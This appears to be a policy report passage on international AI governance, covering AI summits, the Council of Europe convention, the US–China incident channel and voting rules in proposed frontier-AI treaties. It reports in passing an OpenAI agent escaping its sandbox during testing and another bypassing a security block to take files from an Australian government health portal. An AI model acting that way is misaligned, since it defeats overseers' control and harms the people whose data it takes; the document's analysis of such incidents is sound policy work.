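Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, as did China. It concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI and described its initiatives as voluntary. In little more than two years, the number of signatories had roughly tripled, and more general wording on secure and trustworthy AI had replaced the warning about catastrophe. This fits Underdal's law fairly well, but the hosts also had different interests. India would probably have put development first even if every government had been willing to accept strict rules.

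The summits achieved some things quickly. Governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, and researchers published an interim version six months later. By contrast, the UN panel's first report was due at a session 22 months after the Global Digital Compact. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish policies on severe risks before the Paris summit, and most did. A small group of governments and a few companies could start this work without waiting for every UN member, but nobody could penalise a company that broke its promise.

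### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe produced the first binding international treaty on AI, a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Negotiations took about two years and included the United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members. The Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day.

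The parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, and they must assess and reduce the risks. But the convention leaves out or softens the parts that matter most for frontier AI:

- **National defence** is outside its scope altogether.
- **National security** activities are exempt, provided that they respect international law and democratic institutions.
- **Research and development** is exempt until a system is available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights.
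- **Private companies** are covered, but each government may choose whether to apply the convention's principles to them directly or to use "other appropriate measures".

The last provision was a compromise with the United States, which had wanted a treaty about public authorities, so an American signature might not have changed much for American developers. The research exemption would also exclude a model that escaped during internal testing, as OpenAI's did in September 2026, unless the tests endangered someone's rights.

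The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Although this requirement is low, no government ratified the convention in the first year after it opened for signature. The negotiators had accepted weaker wording to keep the support of the United States, where an administration that opposes global AI governance has since taken office.

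### The agreement between Washington and Beijing

Two governments should find it easier to agree than 193, even though each has a veto. The history of their talks on AI is less smooth than that suggests. CCTV's *中美AI“拐点”？* (2026), a programme by China's state broadcaster, recounts the main steps:

- **November 2023:** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping meet near San Francisco, and the two sides agree to hold government talks on AI.
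- **May 14, 2024:** Officials hold the first meeting in Geneva.
- **November 2024:** In Lima, Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.
- **May 2026:** President Trump visits Beijing, and the two governments agree in principle to hold talks on AI.
- **September 2026:** At a summit in Washington, they agree to a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

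The agreement took four months from the Beijing visit but 34 from the San Francisco meeting, because the Geneva meeting had no second round before Biden left office. On the weekend before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks. China's commerce ministry described their conversation as the first on AI within that trade process, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The White House published the agreement less than a week later.

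The dialogue's official name is the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits". The agreement does not require either government to restrict a developer, share a test result or delay a model. They could agree within months because it required so little of them, which makes its speed weak evidence that they could agree on actual limits as quickly.

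### What counts as an incident

The White House did not define the incidents the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. According to Stan, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security before the summit. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reports that Bessent also spoke of agents that escape control. These categories only partly overlap.

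An OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox on September 20, the same weekend as the New York talks. It was clearly out of control for a time, but a government could reasonably decide that it posed no threat to national security. American officials might then say nothing, and Chinese officials who later read about the escape might conclude that the channel did not work.

CCTV cites an American report from September that US forces prepared to board a merchant ship after an AI system wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material, but an officer checked the intelligence in time. If the ship had been Chinese, an urgent call might have prevented a confrontation, but the US would have had to admit a failure to a rival.

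Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says China and the United States still had to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They also had to agree on which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. A person involved on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

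Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV he understood that the channel was already running by early October. That would mean the two governments had a working channel before they had agreed when to use it. This is still better than having no channel, because officials can use their judgement in an obvious emergency. In less obvious cases, they will have reasons to delay, as governments do with disease outbreaks. The channel also depends on companies reporting promptly to their governments.

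### Whether the November exchange took place

The next exchange was due by November 2026. On November 10, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models. A fuller version of the story notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

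Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on AI safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control. Neither that account nor Bessent's remarks the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mention a session of the US–China AI dialogue. On November 24, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for November.

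There is therefore no clear public evidence that officials held a separate session on time. They may have met privately, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Neither would show that the governments had defined an incident.

Bessent did announce that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the Lima statement, which called for human control only over the use of nuclear weapons and for prudence in other military uses of AI. It also covers military uses that the UN resolution leaves out. But Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons, and the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The spoken commitment may help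 in a crisis, but neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

Abiri wants the dialogue to move on to what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could lead to that discussion, but sharing a method is much easier than agreeing that a model that fails the test must not be released.

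### Preparing the ground or using up time

Supporters of the UN process argue that no two countries can make rules for everyone else. The NYU Center on International Cooperation says the UN's main advantage is that it brings all countries together on formally equal terms, which gives its work legitimacy. Any future treaty with inspections or trade restrictions would need many countries to cooperate, and they may be more willing if they helped shape it. The scientific panel could also give them evidence that does not come from an American or Chinese company.

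A recent incident in Australia supports this argument. According to CCTV, in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data met a security block, found a way into a government health data portal and obtained internal files. OpenAI apologised publicly in late September. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia, and most countries are in the same position. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called for secure channels among governments and infrastructure operators worldwide.

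The opposing view is that universal forums produce meetings and summaries while the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, make the decisions. The Geneva session partly supports this view, and even the NYU centre, which favours the process, thinks the UN will struggle to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

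It is harder to show that the UN process has wasted time that governments would otherwise have used. The United States, China and the EU all acted without waiting for the UN. The United States and China reached their agreement between two sessions of the Global Dialogue, and the EU began enforcing its rules on frontier models a month after the Geneva session. Small countries with few AI specialists may lose more, because the officials they send to Geneva and New York cannot work on rules at home, but those countries would not have restrained the leading developers alone.

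The two leading states, the United States and China, have not decided much either. Analysts told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but see AI as central to their economic and military competition, which makes substantial cooperation unlikely soon. Their talks also depend heavily on who is in office. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Global Dialogue's next session, by contrast, has a set date and place that do not depend on the two leaders' relationship.

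The two tracks could support each other if the United States and China agreed on a definition of an AI incident and then offered it to other countries. Yuyuan Tantian suggests that more countries should have a voice in the discussion, which would also benefit China because many developing countries share its positions at the UN. Kratsios's statement suggests that Washington would refuse. The commentary mentions a smaller possibility from Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks federal cooperation with China may be slow and that California, where several leading developers are based, could start first.

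## Decision rules for a frontier AI agreement

Governments have not yet agreed on any limits for frontier models, so there is no treaty to compare with the cases above. But researchers have written several proposals. A few specify who would decide, by what rule and how quickly, and the rest leave the decision rule open.

### Who would decide under the proposals

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and monitor those above 10^22.

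An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would track AI chips, review training runs and adjust technical definitions, but either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the compute thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

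| Decision | Rule | Result if the United States or China objects |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Written approval from both countries' inspectors | The run does not start |
| Change a threshold | Technical body, subject to veto | The old threshold stays |
| Change a threshold in an emergency | Director-General, for 30 days | The old threshold returns after 30 days at the latest |
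| Pause a run that is under way | Technical body, subject to veto | The run can continue |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Council consensus | No inspection takes place |
| Amend the agreement | Council consensus | The text stays as it is |

Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could respond quickly. This gives the other members little say over amendments, because the two council members could change the agreement for everyone without a wider vote or ratification. A country that disliked an amendment could leave, but only after giving 12 months' notice and giving up or disabling its large clusters of AI chips. The council also appoints the Director-General by consensus, for four-year terms. The draft does not say that a Director-General can stay in office if the two governments cannot agree on a successor, so the post could fall vacant, as the seats on the WTO's appeals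 court did.

In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building the decision rule into AI chips. A secure processor attached to each chip would check that the chip's computations followed an agreed set of rules, and would accept new rules only if they carried enough digital signatures. The basic version requires unanimity, because every government or bloc on a short list of approvers must sign.

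Alternatively, states could vote on each update, with some states holding more votes than others. If an update needs *k* of *n* votes, a state with more than *n* − *k* votes can block it alone. Suppose there are 100 votes, an update needs 75, and the United States and China have 26 each. Either can block any update, and one that both support still needs 23 of the other 48 votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block updates, since other states could otherwise slow down the chips a state depends on or pressure it to share its technology. Voting might therefore produce much the same vetoes as a list of approvers.

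The remaining proposals are less specific about voting. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which national AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise a compute threshold. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure its developer paused. The proposal has no rule for resolving a disagreement between institutes, such as one between an American and a Chinese institute.

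*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024, published by Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation) proposes a broad treaty with separate protocols on particular problems. Under the safety protocol, a political council would decide how much risk to accept, and a scientific commission would keep assessing how risky each type of model is. This could save time, because new evidence about a model would not reopen the argument about how much risk is tolerable. But the proposal includes no voting rule for the council and leaves unclear whether a new assessment would take effect without the council's approval. If the members had to choose a voting rule at their first conference, they could fail to agree on one, as the climate talks did over draft Rule 42.

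*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Chatham House, focuses on preparing for an emergency. It recommends that governments keep "off-the-shelf" treaty texts ready, agree in advance on which risks they will not accept, and define the conditions that would trigger domestic emergency powers.

### Why the default matters

The effect of a veto depends on the default, which is what happens if members cannot agree. In the American-Chinese draft, the same two governments hold two kinds of veto. An inspector who withholds approval protects people from a dangerous model, because the training run cannot start without it. But a council member that vetoes a stricter threshold obstructs protection, because the old limit stays in force and larger runs can continue.

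A treaty could let a stricter threshold take effect unless members agreed by consensus to block it, much as the WTO's reverse consensus rule does for dispute rulings. Any one state could then preserve the threshold by refusing to join the others in blocking it.

Small differences in wording can change the default. In one sentence, Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. In the next, they call for a pause if the institutes determine that it does. If the institutes are undecided, the developer has to wait under the first sentence but can continue under the second.

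Cass-Beggs and colleagues address scientific disagreement more directly. They want decisions to follow the most cautious reasonable estimate when experts differ on how risky a model is. This would give developers a reason to improve how risk is measured, but somebody would still have to decide which estimates were reasonable.

If a veto freezes a compute threshold, the threshold becomes looser in practice as algorithms improve. The American-Chinese draft would also restrict research into better algorithms to prevent this.

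Another solution would be to lower the threshold every year unless members decided otherwise. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^24 would be about 4 × 10^21 after five years. If algorithms had stopped improving by then, the threshold would cover many harmless models, and under a consensus rule any single state could block raising it. Letting a qualified majority stop the automatic reductions would be safer.

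The better default depends on how likely a warning is to be correct and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *q* be the probability that the warning is correct, *H* the daily harm from lacking a needed safeguard, and *L* the daily harm from having an unneeded one. Tightening safeguards first and arguing afterwards is better when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, that is, when *q* is greater than *L*/(*H* + *L*). If *H* is nine times *L*, any chance above 10% that the warning is correct is enough. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but they clearly differ between decisions. Delaying one training run for a month does much less harm than switching off a model that hospitals use every day.

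### Expiry dates

An expiry date helps whoever prefers what happens afterward. In the American-Chinese draft, the emergency restriction expires, so a government that opposes it only has to wait 30 days. Under Aarne and Petrie's system, the permission to compute expires instead. Each set of rules might last three months, after which a chip would lock down until its owner installed an update signed by the approvers.

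The 30-day limit protects well against error, since a mistaken restriction ends even if nobody admits the mistake. But a time limit also ends justified restrictions, as happened with the protection for krill in Antarctic waters.

Expiring permissions could also let a government that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips disable everyone else's by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some of the approvers extend the current rules while negotiations continue. But if one signature were enough for an extension, a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needed a majority of three approvers, two of them could threaten to withhold it until the third made concessions.

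Hospitals and banks could keep running existing models during a dispute if the expiry date applied only to chips used for developing new models, or if every chip could fall back on a basic set of permitted computations. The basic set would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

### Double majorities

A double majority requires a proposal to pass in two groups or by two measures, as with the ozone treaty's separate majorities of developed and developing countries. For frontier AI, one group could be the leading AI states and the other the remaining members.

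The rule's effect depends on how the treaty defines the leading group. If the group contains only the United States and China, a majority requires both, so each has a veto. If the group contains five states, including these two, and a proposal needs four votes, either can be outvoted, but the two together can still block the proposal.

Members could instead weight the votes by computing power. Suppose the United States had 70% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and everyone else 15%. If a proposal needed support from states with 65% of the total, only the United States could block it alone. At 90%, China could too. China would be unlikely to accept the 65% threshold, and the United States might object to counting votes this way at all if its share was falling.

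The main advantage of a double majority is that a stricter rule would come with the support of governments that can enforce it on the main developers. Its dangers come from the same requirement:

- **Error:** A justified safeguard could fail because one group was slow to accept the evidence.
- **Capture:** If one leading state had a veto, its AI companies would only need to persuade their own government to block a rule for the whole world.
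- **Abuse:** The leading states could agree on limits that stopped newcomers but left their own existing models alone. The other members, for their part, could demand access to technology in return for their votes.

Membership of the leading group would also have to change as other countries caught up. If existing members decided whom to admit, they could keep newcomers out, so a published measure such as computing power would be a better test for admission.

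### The power to order a stop

A delegated stop power lets an official or technical body halt a training run or the use of a model without waiting for member states. The technical body in the American-Chinese draft could pause a run if monitoring showed worrying capabilities or behaviour, but the draft's general veto clause appears to let the developer's government cancel the pause. The power would be most useful against companies whose governments were willing to let a pause stand.

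An official could easily make a mistake, because testing is still an immature science. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a test's instructions can significantly change a model's score. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. A stop order is therefore easier to justify if a second team has repeated the test and the order lasts only until a fuller investigation ends.

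Companies or governments could capture the testers. Testers depend on companies for access to their models and compete with them for staff. When the UK announced its AI safety institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years. Wilkinson and colleagues say major private laboratories spend more than that in a week. National institutes may be the only testers with clearance to examine a model closely. If so, an American institute would be judging American companies under pressure from an American government that wanted them to stay ahead.

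A rival could abuse the power to order a stop to delay competitors or learn their methods. Under the American-Chinese draft, developers would have to show the technical body all the code and data for a monitored training run. The body would share what it learned about declared runs with both governments, despite rules against copying the data. Limiting the grounds for a stop and publishing the reasons for each one would make abuse easier to detect. So would applying each order to every model with the same dangerous feature, rather than to one company.

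The draft also allows "Protective Actions", under which any member could sabotage or attack facilities on credible evidence that someone was using them to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The draft treats this as a last resort and requires the action to be proportionate, but the council would review it only afterwards. Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war, a much greater harm than the delay a company would suffer from a mistaken pause.

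### A threshold that is too high

To compare three designs, imagine that a treaty restricts training runs above 10^25 operations. A test then finds that a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations can carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The threshold is too high and has to come down. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The treaty has 100 members, including the United States and China, and all of them obey its decisions.
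- The test result arrives on day 0, and a second team confirms it by day 14.
- In the first two designs, members receive 60 days' notice of a proposal, and a change takes effect 90 days after adoption without ratification.
- In the first design, members meet once every 365 days and decide by consensus. The notice period can end at any point in that cycle, so the average wait for the next meeting is 183 days.
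- In the second design, members vote as soon as the notice period ends. At least three quarters support the change, and fewer than a third of members, the number needed to stop it, object during the 90 days.
- In the third design, a technical body takes seven days to write an order, which applies at once. The order stands unless three quarters of the members vote to overturn it.
- The time horizon of the best models doubles every 110 days, or about 3.6 months, as METR found.

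| Design | Days until the lower threshold applies | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual conference, no objection | 347 | 3.2 | 9 times |
| Annual conference, one state objects for a year | 712 | 6.5 | 90 times |
| Three-quarters vote with tacit acceptance | 164 | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| Technical body's order | 21 | 0.2 | 1.1 times |

At the slower long-run pace of one doubling every six and a half months, growth would be about 3.4-fold for the conference without an objection, 1.8-fold for the vote and 1.1-fold for the order.

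If no state objects, the entire 183-day difference between the first two designs comes from waiting for the annual meeting. A consensus body that met every 60 days would take about 194 days on average, a month longer than the vote. Scholefield and colleagues review a similar suggestion, to revise thresholds every couple of months. Voting matters far more when a state objects, because it then saves a further year.

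Tacit acceptance can also be slow. Under the 22-month timetable used for shipping rules, the second design would take about 683 days, nearly twice as long as the annual conference when no state objects. States that want quick updates therefore have to negotiate the notice and waiting periods as carefully as the size of the required majority.

The technical body is much faster, but its order could be wrong. Suppose that on day 60 a new test shows that the model had seen the answers during training and is much less capable than it seemed. The lower threshold has not yet applied to anyone under the first two designs, but developers have already lost 39 days under the third. If the technical body refuses to withdraw its order, members can vote to overturn it on day 120, after another 60 days' notice. But if overturning it required every member's agreement, a single rival of the affected developers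 could keep the mistaken order in force.

The emergency clause in the American-Chinese draft could work just as quickly at first, lowering the threshold on day 21. Unless both governments approved the change, the old threshold would return on day 51. If members then had to wait for an annual conference, the gap in protection would last another 296 days on average.

None of the three designs would restrict the model that revealed the problem, because a lower threshold applies only to later training runs. Restricting that model's use would require a separate power, and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) might already be available for download.

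### Whether the interests of the United States and China decide everything

The comparison assumed that every member obeys. Suppose instead that the United States rejects the lower threshold. At the annual conference, it objects and the current threshold stays. Under the three-quarters rule, it loses the vote but can ignore the result or withdraw. If the technical body issues an order, the United States can tell its developers to disregard the order. In all three cases, American companies continue training, and China has less reason to stop its own companies.

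Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the real obstacle is American and Chinese reluctance. The United States sees no reason to restrict its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and at present it would rather not regulate at all. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. The draft American-Chinese agreement by Scher and colleagues would require such access, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

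The objection convincingly explains why the two countries have not agreed on limits. The incident channel they set up in September 2026 shows that their interests overlap to some extent, but no voting rule could have turned it into a treaty on training.

States' interests are not necessarily fixed, and rules may influence them. Aarne and Petrie model a race in which two powers can keep or break an agreement. In their model, a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to make both sides join and comply, provided that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power and the first to break the agreement has at most a 75% chance of winning.

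A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose the present balance is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a government that breaks the agreement faces a 10% risk of catastrophe and otherwise has a 75% chance of winning, breaking it is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping it. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, breaking it is worth only 0.9. A government that considers a catastrophe worse than losing the race would have even more reason to comply.

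The decision rule can affect these numbers. If inspections and quick decisions let the other side respond sooner, they might cut the first mover's chance of winning from 75% to 60%. Breaking the agreement would then be worth 0.81 at a 10% risk of catastrophe. But the model assumes that the agreement removes the risk of catastrophe and that both governments believe it does. A government that thinks the danger is close to zero, or that expects the other side to cheat undetected, would still race.

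### What rules agreed beforehand could do in a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues expect a serious AI accident or attack to change governments' interests, because inaction would have worse consequences and a veto would be harder to defend. They warn that opportunities to act after such events are short, and that responses work best when institutions, experts and monitoring systems already exist.

One of their examples is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. By late September, governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and it entered into force in October, six months after the accident. The negotiators had a starting point because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on such reporting the year before. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which aims to prevent accidents and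 covers how countries run their power plants, was not ready until 1994 and entered into force in 1996, ten years after Chernobyl.

If the United States and China both wanted to act after an AI disaster, they could agree by telephone without a voting rule. But they could not, in a few days, define the dangerous models, list the large computing clusters, train inspectors, or produce chips whose use can be verified. Preparing a text in advance would mainly save the months or years that these details take.

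States could go further and ratify a dormant protocol, whose duties would begin only after a defined event. One possible trigger would be a finding by any two of five named institutes that a model had copied itself beyond its developer's control. Governments might accept this more readily than immediate limits because it would require little of them at first. If all members had to agree that a crisis had begun, any one of them could block the response when it was most needed. But a single official with the authority to declare a crisis could do so by mistake or to gain power. Wilkinson and colleagues want domestic emergency powers to remain subject to democratic accountability.

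A crisis can also make governments less willing to cooperate. The United States might blame China for an AI-assisted attack, or either government might conclude that it needed stronger models to defend itself. A dormant protocol would not prevent this, and a state could withdraw as soon as the protocol's duties took effect.

If the two countries cooperate, the default will matter most as the fear fades and their old interests return. An emergency limit that needed everyone's consent for renewal would probably lapse then. A limit that continued until members agreed to end it could survive, even if it was badly written and adopted in a panic. A fixed review after a year, at which a qualified majority could end or revise the limit, would let members correct it without allowing a single state to remove it.
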